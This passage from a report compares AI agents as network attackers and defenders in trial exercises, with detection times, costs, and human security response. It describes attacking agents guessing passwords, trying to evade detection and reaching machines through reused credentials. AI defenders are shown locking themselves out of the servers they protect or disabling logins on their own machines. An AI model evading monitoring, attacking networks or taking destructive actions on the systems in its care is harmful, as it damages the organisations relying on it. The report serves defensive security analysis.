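With the two linked organisations, the Opus 4.6 defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent another six hours trying to get around the block and failed. Comparing this with the attack without a defender may overstate the benefit of active defence, because that attacker had far more time. It needed several sessions to take 16 machines, and took only three in its first session of just over four hours.

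The results for alias2-mini also suggest that active defence only partly explains how well the defenders did. Alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing, and never detected the attack. The attacker still took no machines, because the network already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts. These protections probably also helped Opus 4.6.

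### Noise, delay and new routes

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues think their trials overestimate how easily defenders can detect an attacker. They told the attacking agent to work quietly, but it scanned the networks widely and guessed passwords thousands of times, which set off thousands of alerts. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, which suggests that later models are not reliably quiet either.

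The attacker in these exercises also relied mostly on default or reused passwords and passwords it found in files. Changing a password closes such a route immediately, but may do less against an agent that can investigate the network and find another route, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy.

Slowing an attack also caused the agent to lose information. In sessions longer than eight hours, the attacker's scaffold had to summarise earlier work, and the summaries omitted passwords and other findings, so the agent repeated searches. Later agents seem better able to work for long periods, since GPT-6 Astra's median run in Zero Energy lasted 42.6 hours. A delay that hindered Opus 4.6 might only raise the cost of an attack by a newer model, though it would still give defenders more time to respond.

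### How quickly human defenders respond

Human security teams can respond in much less time than the agents took to finish in Zero Energy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs authorised attacks on organisations to test their defences. At one organisation, the security team cut off all three machines that CISA's testers had first taken over, each within 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure*. The testers had to abandon their original route, but when the exercise resumed on the assumption that they already had a foothold, they found others through the organisation's account and cloud settings.

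GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run in Zero Energy took about 16 times as long as that 20-minute response. A team that responded this quickly could have interrupted any of the runs if it had received an alert and understood it. Neither is certain, since the basic alerting system in AISI's cloud trial raised no security alert.

An attacker could also try again. If defenders stopped nine out of ten runs, and the runs were independent, an attacker would need ten attempts on average to succeed. At $168 each, these would cost about $1,700, or less if the defenders ended most of them early. But the attempts would probably not be independent, because detecting one intrusion might lead the organisation to close the route or watch more closely. Zero Energy doesn't measure how much difference this makes, because an agent there isn't penalised for conspicuous activity.

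AI defenders could respond faster than people, but organisations may be reluctant to let them act alone. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. The trials by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues illustrate the risk. One defender locked itself out of the web server it was protecting. Another disabled the password login on its own machine before setting up a replacement, and could do nothing for the rest of the exercise.
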